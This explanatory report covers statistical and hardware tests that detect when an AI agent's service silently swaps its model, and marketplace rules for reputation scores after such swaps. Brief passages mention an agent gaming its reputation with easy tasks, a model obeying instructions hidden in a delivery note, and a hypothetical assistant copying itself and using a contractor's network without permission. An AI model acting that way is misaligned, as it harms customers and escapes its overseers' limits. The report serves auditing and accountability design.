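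Finally, the model can stay the same while the company serving it changes how it runs. The company might quantise the model (store its weights with less precision to save memory), change the temperature, or put its own instructions in front of every request. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for added instructions on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, by comparing the prompt length each company reported with their own count. They found that 44% of 75 endpoints departed from the model's official prompt format, and some of these added hidden instructions.

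### Comparing two batches of answers

A tester who suspects a change can send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the claimed model. The two batches of answers will differ somewhat even if the models are identical. A two-sample test measures whether they differ by more than chance would explain. It assumes that both batches come from the same distribution and rejects that assumption if the difference passes a threshold. The threshold sets the false-alarm rate, often 5%. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real change.

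Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a practical audit. They compare two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. They then calculate a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average matches within the reference batch + average matches within the suspect batch − 2 × average matches between the batches

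If both batches come from the same model, answers match across the batches as often as they do within them, and the MMD is close to zero. Suppose the question is whether an invoice needs an order number, and the only answers are "yes" and "no". The claimed model returns "yes" 90% of the time and the suspect service 60%. Two answers from the claimed model then match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), two from the service match 52% of the time, and an answer from the model matches one from the service 58% of the time. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

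To find out whether 0.18 is large, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new batches and calculate the MMD again. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large the MMD gets by chance. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the tester rejects "same model" if 0.18 is higher than 95% of the values from the random splits.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, or 250 answers from each source. With this sample, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). Replacing the whole model was easier to spot. Among 13 models, the test detected every swap every time, except for swaps within the Llama family, where its power was about 75% for some pairs.

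Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024, each serving one of four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, even after allowing for a common reduction in precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The answers from one company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Liang, one of the co-authors, is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the company did not learn of the study until it was published.

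### Allowing for honest differences

The 2024 test showed that many services differed from the reference, but not why. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how well this test and several others could detect substitution. Text classifiers that can tell unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy did no better than guessing at telling a model from its quantised version. The MMD test lost most of its power when only a small share of the answers came from the altered model. Even with randomness turned off, commercial services never exactly reproduced the output of the same model on the researchers' own machines, so checking for identical text would flag every service.

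The most sensitive method used log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each token. But many services withhold them, and the tester also needs a copy of the model for comparison. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software-based method was reliable against a determined provider.

Tests from 2026 are considerably better, partly because they allow for differences between honest services. Mei and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start with a range of settings that an honest company might use, and accuse a service only if its answers look unusual for all of them. The tester runs each answer through a copy of the claimed model and measures the surprise at each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The score for an answer is:

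z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

An unusual temperature shifts the scores of the whole batch, so Mei and colleagues first find the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. The claimed model would rarely write an answer that scores above 3, but a substitute that wrote only some of the answers will still leave a few with very high scores. The test counts these high-scoring answers and compares the total with the highest number that honest settings normally produce. For typical requests to Qwen3.8-27B, that limit was five in 200.

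The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 ordinary honest endpoints. When another model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and request type. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. After Mei and colleagues adjusted the 2024 test to tolerate the same honest settings, it caught none of the 10% substitutions they tried it on.

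The new test was worst at detecting a model's immediate predecessor. In one case, it caught the older release at most 7% of the time, even when that release wrote a quarter of the answers. This is a serious gap because operators making routine upgrades are likely to swap neighbouring releases. The test also requires the model's weights, so nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could use it on those companies' closed models.

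For closed models, a tester can use the provider's own service as the reference. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that asks about obscure facts at the edge of what a model can recall, because models differ in which of these they get right. The test detected all 155 substitutions across 16 commercial endpoints and raised no false alarms when it compared the 16 models with themselves. Sixteen comparisons is a small number, though, and a test with a false-alarm rate of 17% would still raise no false alarms in that many about one time in twenty.

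*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents IRIS, a test that prompts models to make random choices. IRIS uses a small pilot to estimate how many requests the audit will need, and can also estimate what fraction of traffic goes to another model. An operator that buys access through a router would find that fraction more useful than a yes-or-no answer.

### Testing an agent instead of a model

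These tests assume that the tester controls everything the model reads, but a customer of the invoicing agent controls only the job. The firm's software adds instructions, customer notes and the results of tool calls, and a change in any of these can alter the invoice.

Wang and colleagues measured how often changing only the system prompt makes a test wrongly report a different model. They used five small open models, and the test from *Model Equality Testing* made this error in 10 of 15 cases. For three of the models, adding a single blank space as the system prompt was enough to cause it.

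Their own test offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and records which one it picks. Models have stable preferences among such tools, and a new system prompt rarely changes them. With 20 sets of tools and 50 requests for each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models and all 36 pairs among nine OpenAI models. It made one mistake in the 15 cases with altered system prompts. An audit takes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar.

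This is the most promising method for operators who want to check their supplier. It suits customers less well, because they can't normally give a finished agent a new set of tools. They may also care about changes that the test is designed to ignore. If the bookkeeping firm rewrote its agent's instructions and the agent started adding delivery charges twice, the test would correctly show that the model was the same. Wang and colleagues also warn that a positive result doesn't prove the model was replaced, because serving settings can affect the choice of tools.

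An agent's history can also cause a false alarm. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) tested nine models partway through long conversations and compared their answers with those they gave in fresh ones. The MMD test wrongly rejected all nine, in 55% to 100% of repetitions. When asked for a random digit, one Gemma model gave 3 in 94% of fresh conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones. The invoicing agent, which reads its notes before every job, could fail such a test because it had gained experience.

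Tian addresses this by giving the reference model the same history. The tester sends the whole conversation to the provider's official service several times, then ranks the suspect reply and the official ones by how typical each is of the claimed model. With four official replies, a suspect reply that really came from the claimed model is equally likely to take any of the five places. It would come last by chance one time in five, but in four successive turns only one time in 625. On two closed models, this method had a false-alarm rate of 5.6% and detected 81% of the sessions that contained a substitute. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, checking four turns cost about 45 cents. The bookkeeping firm could use this method because it has the agent's full history, but its customers could not, because they have never seen the firm's instructions or notes.

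Customers also see too few repeated tasks to detect a change. If a customer sent the invoicing agent the same delivery note ten times, the agent might issue ten invoices, and by the tenth its notes would mention the previous nine. Its customers have given it only 400 jobs in total, no two alike. Customers could watch the agent's ratings instead, but a decline takes many tasks to show.

An operator is in a much better position to detect a change, because it can save a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts on the day it approves the model, then send the same prompts every week without the agent's memory. Gao and colleagues suggest using a service's earlier answers as the reference in this way, which also works for closed models. Anthropic's newer models no longer accept custom temperature settings, so the operator has less control over the test than it used to. With a 5% false alarm rate,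 weekly tests would produce two or three false alarms a year even if the model never changed, so a sensible operator would repeat a failed test before acting on it.

A marketplace could run tests on its customers' behalf if operators provided a test mode with the same model and instructions as the paid service, but no stored memories or real invoices. It would have to trust that both used the same model. False accusations would be a bigger problem. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 agents have changed their model silently, and the marketplace's test has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. It would flag 16 of the 20, but also 49 of the 980 that had not changed, so about three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. A flag is a good reason to ask the operator for an explanation, but not to remove a score.

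### Proof from the computer that ran the model

Attestation avoids these statistical problems by producing evidence while the model runs. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area where the machine's owner cannot alter a running program. The hardware computes a hash of the software and model weights in that area and signs it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer's software then checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.

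A valid attestation proves that particular software and weights were running on a genuine chip. The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, but no longer has to trust the company that owns the computer. Even if the weights are secret, the customer can check whether today's hash matches last month's. The customer can't tell from the hash that the model is GPT-6 Sol unless OpenAI publishes the hash for that release.

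Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slowed a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 processor. It produced 15% fewer tokens per second with one request at a time, but only 3% fewer with 64. The first token took 9% longer to arrive with one request and 16% longer with 64. These slowdowns are modest, although the figures are from 2025 and for a small model. Cai and colleagues see adoption as the main obstacle, because providers must install suitable hardware and offer attestation as a service. Customers must also be able to inspect the software behind the hash.

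A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that those weights produced the answer from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Such proofs have been extremely slow to produce. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which a proof took 41 minutes for one prediction by an image-recognition network far smaller than a modern language model. A language model makes a new prediction for every token. In 2025, Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large language models as substantial. The 41-minute figure probably overstates the time needed today, but secure hardware has been much closer to practical use.

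Both methods need the cooperation of whoever runs the model. If the bookkeeping firm ran an open model on a secure server, it could attest to the model, the instructions, the tools and even the memory files at the start of each job. If it calls a closed model, the model runs on the provider's computers, so the firm can attest only to its own software. That would prove that the software requested a named model from the provider and received a reply, but only the provider can attest to the model itself.

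Until providers do so, the best available evidence about a closed model is usually the provider's promise that a fixed name refers to a fixed version. This is weaker than an attestation, but it has some value because a large provider would lose far more from breaking a public promise to all its customers than an anonymous reseller would. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified, and four of the 17 had closed by the time of writing.

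### When a difference matters

People may conclude from a failed test that the model has changed, that the agent's behaviour has changed, or that the change makes the agent worse for its customers. Zhang and colleagues separate the first two conclusions. They treat a drop in accuracy as evidence of different behaviour, and report signs of substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model. They say that even such a match supports the conclusion but does not prove it.

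The third conclusion needs separate evidence as well. The invoicing agent could produce almost any combination:

| What happened | Model differs | Behaviour differs | Matters to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model produces equivalent invoices | Yes | Not noticeably | No |
| New instructions make the agent's emails shorter | No | Yes | Probably not |
| The firm loses its notes on agreed discounts | No | Yes | Yes |
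| A new model mishandles one rare type of delivery | Yes | Hardly at all on average | Yes, for a few customers |

The last case is the most worrying, because a test based on average behaviour would probably miss it. The second case is likely to cause false accusations, because a test that compares text word by word would show a large change when emails became shorter, even if every total was still correct.

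Gao and colleagues tested how closely their statistic, the MMD, tracked differences in accuracy between services on a set of programming tasks. It accounted for about 39% of the variation in those differences. A large MMD was therefore a reason to check the quality of the work, but a poor substitute for checking it. In some cases, both services failed nearly every task but in different ways, which produced a large MMD and almost no difference in accuracy.

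Attestation can show whether the model and software are the same, but not whether the invoices are right, which customers also need to know. A hash changes completely after a harmless security update, but stays the same if the model starts receiving a kind of delivery note that it has never handled well.

A marketplace could check more directly whether the invoicing agent does its job properly. Each month, it could give the agent new delivery notes for which an accountant had already worked out the correct invoices. It would include many partial deliveries, returns and disputed quantities, because ordinary jobs contain too few of them. The results would not reveal which model the firm was using, but they would measure the same thing as the 400 ratings.

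## Rules for carrying a score across a swap

When a marketplace learns that an agent's underlying model has changed, it has to decide what score to show, if any. It could keep the old score, reset it, or count the old ratings at a reduced weight. It could also let the operator keep its score while the new configuration starts with none, or withhold the score until the new configuration passes a test. People who design agent registries have argued for versions of all five rules, mostly without data on how they work in practice.

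### The same record under each rule

Keeping, discounting and resetting differ only in the weight, w, that each old rating gets compared with a new one. The beta score adds one good and one bad rating to every agent's record. After a swap, an agent with r good and s bad ratings under its old model therefore starts with this score:

score = (1 + wr) ÷ (2 + w(r + s))

A w of 1 keeps the old record in full, and a w of 0 erases it. Ratings of the new model always count in full. Suppose the invoicing agent's new model gets 94 of its first 100 invoices right.

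| Rule | Score on the day of the swap | Score after 100 more tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything (w = 1) | 389/402 = 0.968 | 483/502 = 0.962 |
| Discount by half (w = 0.5) | 195/202 = 0.965 | 289/302 = 0.957 |
| Discount heavily (w = 0.1) | 39.8/42 = 0.948 | 133.8/142 = 0.942 |
| Reset (w = 0) | 1/2 = 0.500 | 95/102 = 0.931 |
| Keep the operator's score, reset the configuration's | 0.968 and 0.500 | 0.962 and 0.931 |
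| Hold until a test | None | None until the agent passes |

The choice of rule makes a large difference on the first day. After 100 tasks, keeping the old score and resetting it lead to scores only three points apart, but 100 ratings are too few to tell which is more accurate. A model that gets 94 out of 100 tasks right could have a true success rate from about 87% to 97%, so it may be as good as the old model.

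Telling a 97% model from a 94% model takes far more evidence. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of rated tasks needed for each model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.97 × 0.03 + 0.94 × 0.06) ÷ (0.97 − 0.94)² ≈ 750

The invoicing agent has only 400 ratings under its old model, so the new one would need about 1,350 to compensate. A fall to 80% would show up after about 50 tasks per model. The firm can therefore use ratings to detect a much worse model fairly quickly, but it may well change models again before it can detect a slightly worse one.

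### Keeping the whole score

The April draft of the Agent Name Service (ANS) makes it easy to keep the whole score. An agent gets a new versioned name with every registration but keeps its domain. In a passage on "reputation continuity", Courtney and colleagues note that a scoring service that files ratings under the domain has the agent's full history across versions. They do not require scoring services to file ratings this way.

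Carrying the score over would be sensible for most updates. The draft requires a new registration even for a one-line fix, so a score that restarted with every version would never build up. An operator that returns to its old code must also register it under a new version number. If the bookkeeping firm tried a new model for a week and then went back, its third version would be identical to its first and would have a strong claim to the first version's ratings.

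The draft is much stricter when an agent changes operators. If a different operator registers a version for the same domain, the registration authority must revoke the earlier registration. Selling an unchanged agent therefore triggers a revocation, but replacing its model does not. This is reasonable for tracking who is responsible, but a model change matters more than a sale for predicting how the agent will handle its next invoice.

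*The Shape-Shifting Agent* (Antoine, 2026), an article for the blockchain software company Ethernal, gives a hypothetical example of how the rule could go wrong. An agent with a score of 800 charges $2,000 to audit software for security flaws. Three weeks after a client hires it, the owner switches to a cheaper model. The score stays at 800, and the client learns of the change only when an audit misses a serious bug. Nothing in the ERC-8004 registries would prevent this.

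### Resetting it

Hu and colleagues propose the strictest rule. They would use cryptography to tie an agent's identity to its configuration, so that any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory automatically triggers a new evaluation and a reset. Read literally, this would keep the invoicing agent's record from growing beyond one rating, because its memory can change after every job. They recognise this as a "granularity problem" and leave it unsolved. The reset is a small part of their plan, which relies mainly on monitoring agents as they work and stopping them when they depart from their declared behaviour.

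A participant in the discussion of *ERC-8259*, a draft Ethereum standard for scoring agents, reached a similar rule for different reasons. The participant suggested that it may be simplest for each model to start from scratch, because it is hard to know whether a new model is a retrained version of the old one, or whether somebody could rerun the agent's past interactions to see what changed.

A milder version would reset the score only after a major change, such as a new role for the agent or looser limits on what it may do, and not after small changes to prompts and memory. This avoids most pointless resets, but somebody has to decide which changes are major, and an operator with a good score will want to call every change minor. Upgrades within one model line are likely to be called minor, often wrongly, since the benchmark scores that Fan and colleagues tracked changed by eight points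 on average between generations of the same line.

A marketplace that resets a score is still choosing w, because a reset sets w to 0. Supporters of resets can argue that choosing w is arbitrary, since a marketplace that has decided a change is serious has even less to go on when deciding whether to keep 10% or 40% of the old record. But 0 is the right value only if the old ratings contain no information about the new configuration, which is unlikely because the firm's instructions, tools and customer notes are unchanged.

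A reset can also take away an agent's permission to work. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide*, written for its AgentMesh software, places newly registered agents between 500 and 699 out of 1,000. Agents in that band can typically read data and make changes that aren't sensitive. Access to sensitive data typically starts at 700. If a marketplace used these bands and reset the invoicing agent to 500, the agent might lose access to the customer accounts it needs, so it could not earn the ratings that would restore its access.

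A score of 0.5 can mean that an agent is new or that it fails half its tasks. The *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), a draft standard for publishing agents' trust scores, recommends a starting score between 0.40 and 0.60 for new agents because they have too little history to deserve a better one. In the *ERC-8259* discussion, a developer from Agent Health Monitor, which has scored about 20,000 agent wallets, objected that "limited evidence is not the same as adverse evidence." The company attaches one of four confidence labels to each score, the lowest being "insufficient". A marketplace could label a reset score in the same way, so that customers would know it reflects a lack of history rather than a record of failures.

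Resets also help bad agents. An agent with 160 good ratings out of 400 has a beta score of 0.40, and a reset would raise it to 0.50. Its operator could announce a trivial model change to erase the bad ratings without changing the agent's name. A marketplace can prevent this by not letting any swap raise a score.

### Choosing a discount

*ERC-8259* suggests a middle course in which each upgrade creates a public link from one model to the next and the new model inherits part of the old one's reputation. It doesn't specify how large that part should be.

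Gatta and colleagues separate the level of a reputation from its maturity, and a discount mainly changes the maturity. If w is 0.1, the 400 old ratings count as 40, of which 38.8 are good. The proportion of good ratings is still 97%, but each new rating moves the score about ten times as much.

The right discount depends on how much success rates usually change when operators swap models. Let p be the old success rate, n the number of old ratings, and τ the standard deviation of the change in success rate across many swaps. The old ratings estimate the old model's success rate with a variance of v = p(1 − p)/n. As a forecast for the new model, the same estimate has a variance of v + τ², because the swap adds its own uncertainty. An estimate that uncertain is worth as much as p(1 − p)/(v + τ²) ratings of the new model. Dividing by n gives the weight of each old rating:

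w = v ÷ (v + τ²)

For the invoicing agent, the square root of v is 0.85 percentage points. If swaps never changed success rates, τ would be 0 and w would be 1. If swaps typically changed success rates by 0.85 points, w would be 0.5. If the typical change were about 2.6 points, w would be 0.1.

Kang and colleagues measured differences of 3.3, 2.5 and 0.7 points between their three pairs of models. The root mean square of these differences, 2.4 points, is a rough estimate of τ and gives a w of 0.11. Some of that 2.4 points is noise from the limited number of runs, and subtracting that noise raises w to about 0.15.

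That makes 0.1 look like a reasonable guess, but the benchmark changes that Fan and colleagues measured would give a w below 0.01, so the agent's 400 old ratings would count as about three. That is probably far too low for invoices, since a score near 97% has less room to change than most of the scores in their audit. Neither study measured how often real customers are satisfied before and after a swap, which is what matters here. A marketplace could measure this if its operators declared their swaps. After a few hundred swaps, it could calculate τ separately for invoicing agents, travel agents and so on, and perhaps for upgrades within one provider's range.

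A fixed w would still be a mistake. If the invoicing agent had 4,000 old ratings, a weight of 0.1 would make them count as 400, but the extra ratings would add almost no information about the new model. Under the formula, old ratings can never be worth more than p(1 − p)/τ² new ones, however long the record. With τ at 2.4 points, that limit is about 50. A marketplace would do better to set such a cap than to multiply every record by the same number.

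The discount also compounds with each swap, so if w is 0.1, a rating from two models ago counts for a hundredth as much as a new one. An operator whose provider retires models every few months would never build up much of a record, even if customers noticed no difference between models.

Some scoring systems give ratings less weight as they age, which is simpler because nobody has to report a swap. But a rating's age is a poor guide to whether the model has changed, since an agent can keep one model for a year or use three in a month. Fan and colleagues say their audit does not support a universal schedule for re-evaluating models.

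A score's date can also be misleading. Hood's draft recommends that an agent's trust score be no more than 30 seconds old when a customer relies on it for a payment. But that limit covers only when the score was calculated, so a score calculated ten seconds ago could still rest entirely on ratings of last year's model.

Customers need not all use the same discount. AEGIS (2026), a protocol for governing automated systems, lets each node assess an actor for itself, based partly on its own experience. A marketplace could publish the number of good and bad ratings under each configuration, along with a default score. A large customer that had already tested both models could then choose its own discount.

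### Borrowing evidence from other agents

Other firms may already be using the new model for similar work. If the marketplace lists 20 other invoicing agents on that model and they get 95% of tasks right on average, it would be odd to start this agent at 50%.

The beta score can include this evidence. The marketplace replaces the built-in good and bad ratings with k imaginary ratings, of which a share m are good:

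score = (km + wr) ÷ (k + w(r + s))

Here m is the average success rate of similar agents on the new model, and k depends on how much their success rates vary. If they vary by about five percentage points around the 95% average, k is close to 20. The invoicing agent would then start at 19/20, or 0.950, even after a full reset. With w at 0.1, it would start at 0.963. If it got 94 of its first 100 tasks right, the two scores would become 0.942 and 0.949.

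This makes a reset much less painful for an honest operator and gives customers a more realistic forecast. *The wrapper problem*, a forum post about reputation for agents, makes a related argument that reputation should extend beyond the "wrapper" customers see to the agent's tools. The post acknowledges that tools are built from other tools, so somebody has to decide where to stop. The model is a convenient place for a marketplace to start because so many agents share one. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which most of the listed agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

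But agents with the same model can differ greatly in their instructions and tools. The first firms to adopt a new model may also be unusually careful, in which case their average score would be too high for later adopters. And the method gives operators a new reason to lie, because a firm using a cheap model could claim to use an expensive one to get a better starting score.

### Holding the score until a test

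Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, proposes that when an agent changes version, evidence about the old version should stop counting until somebody has tested the agent again. The title refers to George Akerlof's theory that buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, which drives the owners of good cars out of the market. Mittal argues that agents' listings have the same problem, because a reliable agent and an unreliable one can publish identical claims.

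In Mittal's scheme, an operator publishes its agent's success rate with the test used, the version tested and an expiry date. When the version changes, a customer can give the agent a task whose answer the customer already knows, or rely on a signed report from an independent tester. The tester should publish enough detail for anyone to repeat the test, and could post a bond that it loses if a repeat shows it inflated the results. Mittal admits that a corrupt tester could still profit for a while, and that some skills are too expensive to test twice. Handling a long dispute over a damaged delivery is probably one of them. The paper supports the scheme with economic theory and has no measurements of its own.

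The bookkeeping firm could start by testing the new model on work it has already done. *The Agent Backfill Problem* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes replaying old cases against reference answers and running a new model in "shadow mode", where its responses are compared with the current model's. Replays are awkward when an agent's decisions have had lasting effects. The new model may disagree with a June invoice that a customer has already paid. The firm then has to find out which model was right, and may discover that some of its 388 good ratings were for invoices with mistakes nobody noticed.

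Replaying the same tasks on both models also takes less data than comparing ratings of different tasks, because neither model can get an easier set by luck. Suppose the new model fixes a third of the old model's failures, or 1% of all tasks, but introduces failures on another 4% of all tasks. The success rate then falls from 97% to 94%. Detecting that fall reliably takes about 430 replayed tasks, slightly more than the 400 the firm has stored.

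A marketplace should also set some of the tasks itself, because the operator may have tuned the new agent on the tasks it has stored. For example, the marketplace could use 100 new delivery notes and require at least 95 correct invoices.

| True success rate of the new configuration | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 97% | 92% |
| 94% | 44% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 80% | Almost none |

Such a test would keep out bad replacements and let through most that are as good as the old model, but a 94% model would pass or fail almost by chance. If the firm could retake the test with new tasks after each failure, that model would have an 83% chance of passing within three attempts. The marketplace therefore has to limit retakes or count every attempt in the result.

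A fixed pass mark also avoids rewarding an operator for running a weak test. If the agent only had to show no drift, a small or noisy test would be easy to pass, because almost any difference could be due to chance.

Using new ratings as the test would take less effort but be easier to cheat. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. After a swap, the bookkeeping firm could accept 100 one-line invoices and refuse anything with a return or a partial delivery.

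The firm could stay in business during a hold by keeping the old model working while the new one takes the test. ANS allows two versions of an agent to be active at once and sets no deadline for retiring the older one. This works only if the old model is still available. A firm that waits until its provider shuts the old model down would have no score, and perhaps no income, until the new model passed.

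A waiting period is a weaker form of hold. Antoine describes ERC-8172, a proposed extension to the ERC-8004 registries that delays a change to an agent's registration file and announces it publicly before it takes effect. In Antoine's example, clients have about an hour to react, and an automatic evaluator could reject work if the configuration changed during the job. The proposal sets no minimum delay, so an operator could choose zero. It also covers only changes to the address of the registration file, so there would be no delay if the firm kept that address and replaced the model on its own server.

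### What each rule rewards

If the marketplace keeps the whole score, a firm can build it with an expensive model and keep using it after switching to a cheap one. A mild downgrade is the most profitable. If the new model gets 94% of invoices right, the agent's score will stay above 95% for about 710 tasks, and customers will receive about 43 wrong invoices, twice as many as the old model would have sent. If the cheap model saves the firm 50 cents a task, the firm gains about $355 while the score shows little sign of the downgrade. With w at 0.1, the score would start at 94.8% and never overstate the new model's accuracy by a full percentage point.

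A reset removes this temptation but also penalizes good changes. Suppose the firm moves to a model that gets 99% of invoices right. After about 50 tasks, the agent's score with a reset should overtake what it would have been under full carry-over, because the old model's failures no longer count. A firm that was confident in its new model and could manage with a lower score for those 50 tasks might even choose a reset. A firm installing a worse model never would, so letting operators choose could reveal something about how they expect the new model to perform.

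Security fixes are penalized most. Suppose the old model obeys instructions that a fraudster hides in a delivery note, and the firm replaces it with one that ignores them but handles invoices equally well. Customers are safer, but the ratings will not improve, so the agent needs about 400 tasks to get back to its old score. A firm facing this penalty might put off the change until after a fraud.

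Operators often can't choose the timing either. When OpenAI shuts down the GPT-5 snapshot on December 11, 2026, a strict reset would wipe the score of every agent built on it in the same week. Customers would lose the scores that helped them tell good agents from bad ones just as all those agents changed. A plan the marketplace had already approved would help, but it would have to exist before the provider announced the date.

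Any penalty for declaring a swap is also a reward for hiding it. Let D be the business a firm loses by declaring, q the chance that the marketplace catches a firm that doesn't, and F the cost of being caught. A firm that cares only about money will declare the swap if:

D < q × F

If a reset would cost the bookkeeping firm $2,000 and the marketplace catches one hidden swap in ten, the penalty has to exceed $20,000 to deter the firm from hiding a swap. Similarly, in Mittal's theory, honest claims win out when the total cost of keeping up a false claim exceeds the gain from it.

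The discount that predicts best may therefore not be the best one to use. Suppose the evidence supports a w of 0.1, but most operators hide their swaps at that level. A w of 0.3 would make honest agents' scores slightly too high, but it could still give customers better forecasts overall because more operators would declare. A marketplace can also lower D without inflating any scores, by starting agents from the average for their new model or by paying for the test. Keeping the whole score reduces D to zero, but then declaring a swap has no effect on the score.

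### When nobody can see the swap

If the marketplace can't detect swaps, an operator that doesn't disclose one keeps its full score, whether the rule is to reset, discount or hold scores. Only operators that disclose swaps are penalized, and they compete with operators that don't. A strict reset is then the worst rule because it penalizes honesty the most.

Rules that treat every agent alike still work. A forgetting factor applied to all agents would limit how long a firm can benefit from an old model's record, though it would also disadvantage agents that haven't changed.

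Regular tests are more precise. If the marketplace gave every agent the 100-task test each month, an agent that had secretly moved to an 80% model would almost certainly fail the next one. One that had moved to a 94% model would have a 56% chance of failing each month. An unchanged 97% agent would also fail about once a year by chance, so the marketplace should give any agent that fails a longer test before changing its score. Because regular tests are expensive, a marketplace might reasonably reserve them for agents that handle a lot of money.

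The marketplace could also put the burden of proof on the operator. An agent whose attestations show that its configuration has stayed the same would keep its old ratings at full weight, while all other agents' ratings would gradually count for less. Operators could then no longer protect a score by staying silent about a swap. This would be hard on firms that use closed models because they can't attest to the model themselves, so the marketplace could accept a provider's promise of a fixed version instead.

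The operator's own score also survives, because it doesn't depend on knowing which model did the work. If the operator hides a swap and the new model gets invoices wrong, the bad ratings still count toward the operator's score.

### Separate scores for the firm and the configuration

A marketplace could split the score in two so that the part unaffected by a swap carries over. One score would describe how well the current configuration does its tasks, and the other how the firm treats its customers. Suppose the firm corrected ten of its 12 bad invoices within a day and ignored the other two. Those 12 cases remain evidence of the firm's conduct whichever model it uses next. But they are very few, and give a beta score of only 11/14, or 0.79. A conduct score therefore needs other evidence, such as whether the firm declared its past swaps and tested its agent before each one.

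Several designs already allow for this. The ANS draft lets an operator add a legal entity identifier, a standard code for organisations, so that a scoring service can combine the records of all its agents. The code is optional, so a firm with a bad record can leave it out. *ERC-8259*'s proposer is considering separate scores for an agent's behaviour, economic record and governance history, among other things. Another participant in the discussion warned that so many measures would produce mostly noise. That objection is fair for five scores based on 400 ratings, but much weaker for two scores that draw largely on different evidence.

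An agent's tendency to break workplace rules belongs in the configuration's score, along with its arithmetic. That tendency can also depend on the model, as the experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests. If the invoicing agent starts billing for goods that never arrived, customers may call it dishonest, but the cause could be the new model. The firm's score should cover only what people at the firm decided, including how long they let the false billing continue.

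Combining the two scores into one number could easily bring the old problem back. Averaging the firm's 0.968 with the configuration's 0.500 would give 0.734, which describes neither. Hood recommends against simple averages for this reason and suggests that a low score on some dimensions should dominate the total. The marketplace could instead show customers both scores and limit the size of the jobs an agent accepts until its configuration has its own record.

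Two scores would also solve the problem of a sale. If a competitor bought the invoicing agent and changed nothing, the configuration would keep its 388 good ratings, but the conduct score would be the new owner's. If the old firm kept the agent and replaced the model, the conduct score would stay, but the configuration would need to build up ratings again.

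## Who can be held to account after a silent change

When an agent makes a costly mistake, its customer needs to know who must answer for it (accountability) to get the money back, and its engineers need to know which configuration made it and why (attribution). A stable identifier helps with accountability because it leads back to the operator, but it doesn't help with attribution if the configuration behind it has changed and nobody kept a record.

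According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), investigators have to find out both which system caused the harm and on whose authority it was acting. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes two tools that would help. "Identity binding" links an agent or its actions to a person or company that the law recognises, while "certification" would give assurance about how the agent behaves.

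People can know which version of an agent acted without knowing who ran it, or the other way round. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and calls in models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI reports that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The logs record the exact build of the agent that approved this, but nobody admits to running it. The invoicing agent's customers have the opposite problem, since they know who runs the agent but not which model it was using.

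### A wrong invoice and two model changes

Suppose the invoicing agent bills a customer $12,000 on November 9 without applying an agreed 10% discount, which would have made the bill $10,800. The customer pays the $12,000, and their accountant notices the mistake on November 30.

By then the agent's model had changed twice. The bookkeeping firm used a name that always points to its provider's newest model, and the provider moved that name from model A to model B at some time on November 9. On November 18 the firm switched to model C, from a different provider. The firm did not tell its customers about either change.

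The firm is still accountable after a silent change of model. The customer writes to the firm, which checks the agreement and refunds $1,200, and nobody needs to know which model wrote the invoice. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends giving every AI identity a designated human owner who is answerable for it, so the customer would also know whom to write to.

The firm still has good reasons to find the cause. Other customers may have lost their discounts, and the provider may owe the firm money. The marketplace also has to decide which configuration should get the bad rating. Giving the agent the same job again would test only model C, which applies the discount correctly, so the result can't show how A or B handled it.

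### What an investigator would need

*Who Governs the Machine?* proposes a procedure for such incidents: identify the agent, reconstruct what it did, work out which governance failures contributed, and assign accountability. Reconstructing what the agent did in the case of the wrong invoice would require these records.

| Record | Who holds it | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| The delivery note and the customer's message | Customer and firm | Whether the agent had the right information |
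| The agent's instructions and tools on November 9 | Firm | Whether the firm's own rules caused the error |
| The agent's customer notes as they stood that morning | Firm, if it keeps old copies | Whether the agent knew about the discount |
| The full text sent to the model, and its reply | Firm, and perhaps the provider for a while | What the model read and wrote |
| Results from the accounting software | Firm and the software's supplier | Whether a tool returned the wrong price |
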